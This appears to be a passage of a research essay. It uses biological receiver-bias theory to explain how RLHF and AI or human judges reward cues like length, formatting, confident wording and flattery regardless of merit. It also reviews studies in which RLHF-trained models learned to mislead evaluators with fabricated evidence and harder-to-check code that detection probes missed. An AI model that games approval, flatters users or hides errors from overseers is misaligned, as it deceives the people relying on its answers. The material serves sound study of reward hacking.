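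Biases also don't necessarily carry over from one task to another. Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, selected networks for their food preferences and measured whether their mate preferences changed too. The networks came to prefer mates of a similar colour to the food, but the effect was small and inconsistent. When Fuller selected for both at once, the two preferences evolved independently.

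These criticisms don't refute the basic idea that a recogniser will respond too strongly to some things it has never met. They do make it doubtful that a simple model can predict which things, because that depends on what the recogniser was shown. One of Dawkins and Guilford's concerns, that artificial networks may not resemble a bird's brain, matters less for AI, since a reward model is itself an artificial neural network. But a reward model is far larger than these simple networks and learns from text, so we can't infer its preferences from theirs.

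### Why receivers don't learn to resist

Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, used a simple game to ask why evolution doesn't remove these biases. A receiver decides how much effort, x, to put in for a sender. For example, a female bird might be deciding how much to invest in breeding with a male. The sender's payoff is x, so it always gains from more effort by the receiver. The receiver's payoff is x − x², which is highest when x is 0.5.

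At an effort of 0.5, the sender gets 0.5 and the receiver 0.25. If the sender can raise the effort to 0.6, it gains 20 per cent, while the receiver's payoff falls only to 0.24, a loss of 4 per cent. Because mild exaggeration harms the receiver so little, the receiver has only a weak incentive to resist it. The receiver's losses grow quickly at higher levels of effort, and at an effort of 1 it gets nothing.

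When senders had only one possible appearance, the effort they obtained from receivers settled at 0.5. Enquist and colleagues then gave senders a choice of appearances and gave receivers a separate inherited response to each. They let 100 senders and 100 receivers evolve for 15,000 generations. With two or more appearances, the game never settled, and the more appearances there were, the more effort senders obtained.

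This happened because selection does not act on how receivers respond to an appearance that no sender uses, so mutations change those responses at random. If each response is equally likely to have drifted to any value between 0 and 1, a single unused appearance has a 10 per cent chance of drawing an effort above 0.9. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent among 10 unused appearances and over 99 per cent among 50. Once a sender happens to use such an appearance, that appearance spreads. Receivers gradually evolve to respond to it less, but meanwhile their responses to other appearances have drifted.

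No real animal could have a separate response to every possible stimulus, because even 1,000 on-off receptors have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Enquist and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with neural networks as receivers. Because the networks generalised from familiar signals to new ones, senders manipulated them less, but some manipulation persisted. Giving the networks more receptors made them easier to manipulate on average, since a receiver that can perceive more gives senders more ways to influence it.

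Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *The evolution of signal form*, considered a different explanation, that exaggerated signals evolve because receivers learn them faster. They argue that faster learning can't drive the evolution of signals that burden the sender unless the senders are related or the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly. Otherwise, presumably, one sender bears the burden of a memorable signal and an unrelated sender benefits from the receiver's improved memory. The paper's simulations instead supported receiver bias as the cause.

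Kamo and colleagues' exceptions could matter for AI. A language model that serves millions of people is in effect one sender that repeatedly reaches many of the same receivers. If people learn to trust a style that the model uses consistently, that trust benefits the same model the next time they use it.

### How much does selection favour the cue?

Even a small bias can have large effects when there are many candidates to choose from. Suppose that an overseer's approval of an answer, S, is

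**S = V + bC**

where V is the answer's merit, C is the amount of some approval cue, and b is how much approval one unit of the cue is worth. Suppose also that V and C are independent and follow bell-shaped distributions. The spread of each is its standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically differ from the average.

If the overseer picks the best of 100 answers, the winner's approval will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Because V and C are independent, the standard deviation of S is

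**spread of S = √(spread of V² + b² × spread of C²)**

The gain in approval is divided between merit and the cue in proportion to how much each contributes to the variation in S. This gives

**rise in merit = 2.5 × spread of V² ÷ spread of S**

**rise in cue = 2.5 × b × spread of C² ÷ spread of S**

If b = 0.5 and merit and the cue each have a spread of 1, the spread of S is about 1.12. Merit then rises by 2.24 and the cue by 1.12. If merit's spread is only 0.3, merit rises by 0.39 and the cue by 2.15. The table uses the more exact figure of 2.51 standard deviations and keeps the cue's spread at 1.

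| Spread of merit | Rise in approval | Rise in merit | Rise in cue | Share of approval gain due to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 1.77 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 0.39 | 2.15 | 74% |

The overseer has the same bias in every row. The cue mostly determines the choice when selection has few other differences between the candidates to act on. If all 100 answers are about equally good, the choice has to depend mostly on something other than quality. This could happen when a problem is so hard that every answer is wrong, and the overseer chooses the most convincing one. It could also happen, with less harm, when a problem is so easy that every answer is right.

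The case is slightly different when answers vary widely in merit but the overseer has trouble seeing it. Suppose merit has a spread of 1, but each unit adds only 0.3 to approval. The cue again rises by 2.15, but merit rises by 1.29. The overseer still gets a better answer than one chosen at random, but only about half the 2.51 improvement in merit that perfect judgement would have brought.

Merit never falls in this model, because choosing from more answers raises both merit and the cue in a fixed ratio. For the chosen answer to be worse than average, a stronger cue has to go with lower merit, as when an answer omits a necessary warning to sound confident. With a merit spread of 0.3, merit falls if its correlation with the cue is below −0.6. At a correlation of −0.8, picking the most approved of 100 answers raises approval by 0.79 but lowers merit by 0.24.

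A rare but powerful cue can also remove most of the benefit of choosing among many answers. Suppose two of the 100 answers contain a cue worth 10 points of approval, far more than merit varies. One of those two will win, so the overseer is choosing the better of two answers rather than the best of 100, and merit rises by only 0.56 instead of 2.51. Such a cue meets the strict definition of a supernormal stimulus.

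The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The usual, simpler version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the example, approval is the measure and merit is what the overseer wants. How badly the measure fails depends on the spreads, the size of the bias and whether the cue and merit conflict.

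### From picking answers to training a model

Picking the best of 100 answers leaves the model unchanged, whereas RLHF changes it by calculating how to adjust all its connections at once to favour high-scoring answers. Evolution relies on random mutations instead of such a calculation.

The difference need not change the balance between merit and cue. A common form of RLHF rewards the model for high scores and penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal solution keeps the original range of answers but multiplies the probability of each by a factor proportional to exp(S/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. In the example above, this raises merit by its spread squared divided by β, and the cue by b times its spread squared divided by β. With a merit spread of 0.3, the cue rises about 5.6 times as much as merit, the same ratio as when the overseer picks the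 best of 100.

The cue can take over under either process for the same reason, even though real training doesn't reach this ideal and real answers don't follow neat bell curves. Training may also spread a cue further than selection between answers would, because the same connections produce answers to many requests. A style that wins approval on one subject could then become more common on subjects where it has no value.

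### When the receiver can't adapt

In nature, senders and receivers of signals usually both evolve. Enquist and colleagues let senders and neural-network receivers evolve together for 150,000 generations, then stopped one side from evolving. When the receivers stopped evolving, senders became better at manipulating them. When the senders stopped instead, receivers evolved the level of effort that was best for themselves.

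William Rice ran a similar experiment on living animals, described in UC Santa Cruz's *Females and Males May Continually Coevolve in an Antagonistic Dance* (1996). He let male fruit flies evolve for 41 generations while preventing the females from evolving in response. Each generation started with about 800 males and 600 females. After 30 generations, the males left 24 per cent more sons than the first males had, and many more of their mates died early, apparently because the males' seminal fluid had become more toxic. The experiment is evidence about the danger of a receiver that can't adapt, but it is weak evidence about supernormal stimuli because the males' advantage was at least partly chemical.

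A reward model is often in the same position as Rice's females. If developers train it once and then use it unchanged, the language model has many chances to find answers that the reward model overrates. Human raters, unlike a fixed reward model, can get tired of a trick. Enquist and colleagues similarly expect advertisements to lose their effect as consumers get used to them.

The reward model is also in a worse position than the animals because its mistakes don't harm it. A fly or a host bird that responds badly leaves fewer offspring, but when a reward model gives a bad answer a high score, the harm falls on the people who use the answer. The model will improve only if somebody notices the problem and retrains it.

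But developers can do things that evolution can't. They can stop training the language model, collect new judgements of its current answers and train the reward model on those, as in the simulation where only receivers evolved. Receivers in the simulations were vulnerable because nothing tested their responses to appearances that no sender was using, but developers can test the reward model on some answers that no language model has produced yet.

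Retraining the reward model works only if the new judgements reflect merit. If the human raters respond to the cue too, retraining teaches the model that the cue is part of what makes an answer good, much as a young parent bird in Lotem's model learns to treat a cuckoo chick as its own. Developers also can't test every possible answer, so a repaired reward model will still have biases that nobody has looked for.

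### Interests, costs and untried signals

Enquist and colleagues give three conditions for manipulation to evolve: senders have many possible signals, receivers act after observing them, and the two sides' interests conflict. RLHF clearly meets the first two. A language model can write an enormous variety of answers, and the judge reads an answer before scoring it.

The interests of a language model's user and the model's training conflict only partly. A user who ignored everything the model wrote would lose its useful answers as well as its misleading ones, whereas a bird hosting a common cuckoo chick would do best to ignore it, because the chick destroys the host's brood. A closer comparison is a parent bird and its own chick. Both gain when the parent responds to begging, but their interests may differ over how much food the parent should provide. With a language model, the conflict arises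 if training favours answers that win more approval than they deserve.

Enquist and colleagues point out that the best level of response to a chick or a suitor is difficult to establish, so small departures from it can go unnoticed. This makes manipulation harder to measure. An overseer can likewise fail to notice that a helpful answer is a little more persuasive than it should be.

A language model also gives up much less than a bird does to produce a signal. A begging chick uses energy and may attract predators, which can limit exaggeration. When Enquist and colleagues penalized senders for using half the appearances in their game, senders still used them often, but the average level of manipulation was somewhat lower. A language model can write a confident sentence as easily as a doubtful one, so Zahavi's argument that handicaps keep signals honest gives little reassurance here. The RLHF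 penalty is a handicap of a kind, but it applies to unusual answers, whether or not they are honest.

Manipulation can also be less conspicuous when signals take little effort to produce. Biologists expect more conflict to produce larger and more elaborate displays. Enquist and colleagues compare plain road signs, which exist to direct traffic, with the bigger and more decorated signs of shops and restaurants. A language model doesn't need such displays if a small change of wording works as well and takes no extra effort.

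Finally, a sender can exploit a preference only if it produces the preferred signal. Enquist and colleagues cite studies of frogs and fish in which females prefer a male trait that the males of their own species lack. Language models have the same limitation, because RLHF can reinforce only answers the model generates during training.

The penalty for unusual answers strengthens this limit. Suppose a cue adds 3β to an answer's score. In the ideal solution described above, this multiplies the odds of the cue appearing by about 20. If the original model used the cue in 1 per cent of its answers, the trained model will use it in about 17 per cent. If the original rate was 1 in 10,000, the rate will rise to only about 0.2 per cent. Training should therefore amplify common human habits of persuasion more readily than it produces strange new ones. With a weaker penalty or much longer training,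 even rare cues could become common.

### What the biology adds to Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure may fail when it is optimized, but the law doesn't identify which features judges will reward instead of merit. Research on signal receivers gives some more specific predictions, although experiments on trained language models are needed to test whether they hold there.

A judge that has learned from pairs of good and bad answers should tend to favour answers that exaggerate the differences between the two. If the better answer in each training pair usually gave slightly more detail, the judge may give its highest score to an answer with more detail than any good answer it saw. If it treats detail as animals treat colour, its approval should fall at some point as detail increases further. If it treats detail as animals treat loudness, or follows a rule as people often do, its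 approval may keep rising. Testers can find out which happens by adding detail to answers without making them better or worse.

Another prediction is that some effective cues will never have been linked to merit. Nobody has seen a gull with white bands on its bill, yet the bands increase pecking. This differs from most illustrations of Goodhart's law, in which the measure starts out as a reasonable guide and then stops being one. Checking only the features that used to accompany good answers would miss cues like the white bands.

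The biology also predicts that exploitative signals will change over time. In Enquist and colleagues' simulations, receivers became less responsive to one signal and senders moved on to another, so no signal dominated permanently. If developers retrain a reward model against each cue they find, they should expect different cues to appear. Less frequent use of the old cue would then be weak evidence that the reward model had become harder to exploit.

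A more capable judge isn't necessarily safer. It may recognise merit better and so rely less on cues, but it may also respond to subtler features that a simpler judge would miss. Enquist and colleagues' larger networks were easier to manipulate on average, though those networks were tiny and their task was artificial. Two judges trained on the same examples may have different hidden preferences, so an answer that exploits one won't necessarily exploit the other. An answer is more likely to exploit both if the judges share a bias in their training data, since both would have learned the same mistake.

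## Which features win approval from human and AI judges regardless of merit?

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) warned that people notice fewer factual errors in answers that sound more assertive. Researchers have since tested other features suspected of winning approval, on people and on AI judges, which include reward models and general-purpose language models that developers ask to compare two answers. The best tests change one feature of an answer without changing its content, or measure separately whether the answer is correct.

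### Length

People trust an answer more when it comes with a longer explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some people saw an answer with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, while others saw the same answer with a short explanation of 24 to 34 words or no explanation.

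People were more confident when explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a typical participant would have rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for explanations in general. When a model's answer was correct, adding an explanation raised the share of people who agreed with it from 67 to 78 per cent. But people also accepted more wrong answers that came with an explanation, and got only 17 per cent of those questions right.

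AI judges vary more. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five language models 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. It also gave them 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other answer. A judge with no preference would score 0.

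| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers comes from a difference of six pairs and may be due to chance. All five models are now old, so the figures are better evidence that judges differ than of how current judges behave. When Soumik cut answers short, so that the longer one was more complete, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time. So a judge that favours padding can still recognise when an answer is incomplete.

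Length seems to matter more in ordinary comparisons, where longer answers often say more, than in comparisons between answers of similar length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won 57 per cent. Some of that drop may have occurred because the shorter summaries in the first test left out information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, but also a study in which GPT-4 preferred long wrong answers to short right ones.

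Once the summaries were equal in length, their order became important. Zarei and colleagues made the judges pick a winner, then swapped the order and asked again. In 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, the judges chose the same position both times, and so switched to the other summary. Soumik found almost no preference for either position, but those judges could declare a tie and the two answers were identical. This difference fits the idea that a cue matters most when a judge has to choose and sees little difference in merit. However, in Zarei and colleagues' study, the pairs on which judges switched were hardly more alike than the others.

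### Formatting

Four of Soumik's five AI judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content. To check whether markdown was simply easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while the same four AI judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Soumik concludes that the AI judges are biased, but two people judging 30 pairs is weak evidence of what readers like.

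A larger study suggests that people like lists about as much as reward models do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 pairs of answers for each. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the rewriting itself is less likely to explain a preference. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models and three general-purpose language models.

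The models preferred the list version 89.5 per cent of the time, and the wordier version in the length test 60.1 per cent of the time. Reward models and people chose lists about equally often. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the answer with a list in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer had a list, so the models may have learned this preference from people.

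*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found a similar pattern in votes on a French website that compares language models. The odds of winning were 12 to 20 per cent higher for each standard deviation of extra bold text, depending on how highly rated the competing models were. But models that use more bold text may also write better answers. According to the paper, only an experiment that held content fixed could separate the effect of bold text from that of answer quality.

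### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. For the same answer, some people read that the model was "not sure", others that it was "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence in the answer rose with each level of stated certainty, for all three models tested.

Plain statements can also make people too trusting. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages from an AI that was following instructions to place puzzle pieces. The AI had placed 36 per cent of the pieces correctly, but people who saw generic messages rated the correctness of its placements at 78 out of 100. With hedged messages, the rating fell to 56, and the share of wrong moves that people accepted fell from 78 to 36 per cent. Hedging also made people better at telling right moves from wrong ones.

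A model's stated confidence can also make people surer of their own answers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people answered questions with a model's help. Those who saw the model's answer and its confidence were 85 per cent confident in their own answers on average, against 78 per cent for those who saw only the model's answer. Both groups were about 70 per cent accurate.

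The most extensive test of AI judges is a study of peer review, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). It used 504 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. A language model rewrote each paper in two versions, one confident and one cautious, under instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six other models then reviewed each version separately and rated it out of 10.

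| AI reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Same rating | Average ratings (confident, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1, 5.3 |

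All six favoured the confident versions. The average differences are small, but they can matter for papers near the acceptance threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version of 21 per cent of the papers, and only the cautious version of 2.8 per cent. Rewriting the papers to sound like native or non-native English writers made little difference.

The effect is mostly a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, while the confident versions had a rate much closer to that of the originals. All six models rated the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions higher. In follow-up tests on three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings every time, but adding emphatic words to the cautious versions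 did not reliably raise them.

It is debatable whether the two versions had equal merit. A reviewer who reads that a method "appears" to work may reasonably suspect the researchers have doubts. An automated check also found the cautious versions somewhat less consistent with the originals than the confident ones, although the gap shrank once the researchers removed the hedges. Still, the methods and results were the same in both, so a good reviewer should not have needed to rely much on tone. No human reviewers were given the rewritten papers, so the study can't show whether people would have done better.

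Readers often disagree about how confident a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty, using 240 pairs. Their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average judgement better than a typical participant did. The study didn't test whether texts that sound more certain win more approval.

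In the same study, five language models paraphrased single sentences reporting scientific findings, and between 37.5 and 64 per cent of the paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a text more certain as to make it less certain. This is a problem for experiments that use language models to rewrite answers, because an answer rewritten only to be longer or better formatted might also sound more certain, and a judge might prefer it for that reason.

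### Agreement and flattery

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with its users or flatters them too much. The strongest evidence that people reward sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise their actions.

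People rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, where readers had already found them at fault, following the replies probably left people worse off, as the biological definition of manipulation requires. In one experiment, varying the reply's warmth separately had no significant effect on rated quality, which suggests that people were responding more to the endorsement than to a friendly tone.

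But these experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show whether people liked endorsement or just disliked criticism. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model: one with no special instructions, one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic, and one that was strongly sycophantic.

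People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5) and found it less respectful. But they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. In tests with two possible answers, the ordinary version chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, whereas a neutral model would average 50 per cent.

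In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 per cent. The most reliable version was the least liked. But Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results don't show that people would prefer a wrong answer to a right one. People may also have liked the accuracy-first version less because it sounded colder.

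Heavy flattery can backfire. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings of trust and competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirming ones, then fell for the most flattering. Gull chicks similarly pecked less at rods that were too thick. A model would win the most approval by flattering people moderately, which is also harder to notice.

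Some people choose a sycophantic model even when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI won 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Their choice may have been sensible if they wanted company, but it would be a mistaken judgement of whose advice was best.

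Bharadwaj and colleagues got a different result for flattery. Their human judges chose the flattering answer only about half the time, while the general-purpose AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that the human judges were rating answers to somebody else's question, so the flattery wasn't aimed at them. If so, users who rate their own conversations may be more easily swayed by flattery than raters hired to read other people's.

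### Where people and AI judges differ

Human and AI judges can both favour lists and confident wording, but reward models also give higher scores for some features that people don't favour. In the tests of jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated with slightly less human approval (−0.12 on average) but a higher score from a reward model (+0.36).

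A reward model can turn a weak human tendency into a strong one. When only one answer in the training data contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time, though the jargon may not have been the reason. The reward models learned this pattern and came to favour jargon much more than people did.

The clearest comparison of human and AI judges on a single task concerns authorship labels. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, with 30 versions by GPT-4. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. Some saw correct labels and others saw the labels swapped.

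People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8 per cent of the time when it was labelled correctly and 61.5 per cent when it was credited to Queneau. Language models chose it 29.8 and 64.1 per cent of the time. The text was the same, so the label alone raised the rate by 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain the models' bias, because the bias was about as strong when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The researchers didn't repeat that test with people. They suggest that the models learned the bias from human writing and ratings.

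Comparing an AI judge's ratings with people's ratings can't reveal biases they share. The comparison is more useful when the ratings disagree, since that can draw attention to a cue, such as jargon, that only one of them favours.

### Are some of these cues informative?

A list can improve an answer by making instructions easier to follow. Confident wording can also be useful, if the model uses it only when it is likely to be right.

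Steyvers and colleagues tested this using the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer. Given a right and a wrong answer, this probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 59 to 60 per cent. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so wording that had misled them when it was unrelated to accuracy now helped them.

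A judge can score well by following a cue that usually accompanies the correct answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied AI judges of answers about images and found that they tended to favour the more informative answer. The judges were right more than 65 per cent of the time on the original test, in which the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32 per cent of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50 per cent, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that always chose the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would have scored 68 per cent on the first test and 50 per cent on the second. The judges' score on the original test was therefore weak evidence that they could recognise a correct answer.

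An experimenter can separate a useful cue from a misleading one only by varying the cue and correctness independently. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did this for tone by randomly assigning hedged, neutral or confident wording to explanations with and without errors. If confident wording raises approval as much for wrong answers as for right ones, the judge is responding to the wording itself.

Whether that response does harm depends on how often the cue accompanies merit. Suppose 80 per cent of confident answers are right, compared with 50 per cent of hesitant ones. A judge who can't check the answers should prefer the confident ones. But if training on approval makes wrong answers sound just as confident as right ones, this preference no longer helps.

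## Does training on approval teach a model to win it without merit?

To test whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing, researchers have to compare a model before and after training, and measure correctness separately from approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment of this kind, found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF, even though its answers were hardly more correct. Other researchers later found serious faults in how the team had trained some of its models. Companies that trained chatbots on users' reactions have since published further evidence, some of it from very large numbers of real conversations.

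### Approval up, correctness flat

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is merit, such as whether a program works. The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment, and it is the only one that shapes the model. But if the training reward has the same weaknesses as human judgment, a model that learns to exploit them may also mislead people.

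The team chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a program, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model, built from people's judgements of arguments about such questions. They trained another with a general reward model, built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This resembled how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they used an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward matched people's verdicts better than the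 full set of tests, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49. Two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

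| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance.

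In all three cases, most evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The programming result is only just statistically significant, though, because there were few programmers.

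The time limit was too short for most people to read a whole passage, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take around a quarter of an hour to read. The readers therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, so the reading result measures how well training exploits people who can't properly check an answer.

### What the models learned

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. The model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its answer. It also quoted the passage selectively, argued consistently for one side, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

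The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the problem's full set of tests, against 58.3 per cent for the original model's, yet evaluators spotted the error in the original program and missed the errors in the trained model's. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer separate, labelled parts. They contained fewer of the obvious slips people look for first.

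Much of this is more like a cuckoo egg that matches the host's eggs than an exaggerated begging call, because training removed signs that evaluators use to recognise a bad answer.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a particular behaviour. Other researchers had used a probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it encountered a trigger. Given one flawed and one sound program from that model, the probe would rate the flawed one more suspicious 99.3 per cent of the time. On the RLHF-trained model, a similar probe did little better than chance, even after Wen's team tried to improve it.

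A method that catches planted deception may therefore miss misleading answers that arise from training on approval. One possible reason is that the trained model can't detect the error in a program it has written, so its internal activity may contain no sign of the error for a probe to find.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment. When they repeated the reading task with the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Even before RLHF, the original team's released model chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

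Chandna and colleagues found two likely causes in the code. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could not check which answer was right. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the question, its answer was no for 86 to 88 per cent of them.

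These faults left training very little room to improve merit. If 13 per cent of the shortened stories contained the answer and the model had to guess on the rest, even a perfect reader would be right only about 57 per cent of the time, unless the wording of the options gave the answer away. The original model started at about 52 per cent and finished at about 50. But the argument could come to sound much more convincing. In the earlier formula for approval, S = V + bC, merit contributed almost nothing to the differences between scores.

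Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both models. Llama 2 can't handle such long texts, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also asked the model to reason before it answered, and made smaller changes to the instructions. This time, training on the reward model's approval raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, the opposite of the original result.

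To find out which change mattered, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they define here as training reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. Something about the newer model or the new instructions was enough to prevent it. The missing story therefore can't by itself explain the original reward hacking, and the researchers did not test the other changes separately.

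Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the question Wen and colleagues asked. A model whose accuracy stays near chance can still become more persuasive, but only a test with people would reveal this, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. They also did not retrain the model that used the task-specific reward, although its reward model lacked the story too. Each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days, and their budget was small.

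The faults in the programming task look less serious. About 30 per cent of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, so it received them with the end missing. Its programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on this task either.

### What survives the criticism

The original team replied that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. They argued that withholding the story was a way to simulate realistic supervision, since people with little time can't check a long text either. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for doing so.

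Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these choices and presents the training as standard practice. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the list also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, although that model received part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what had happened.

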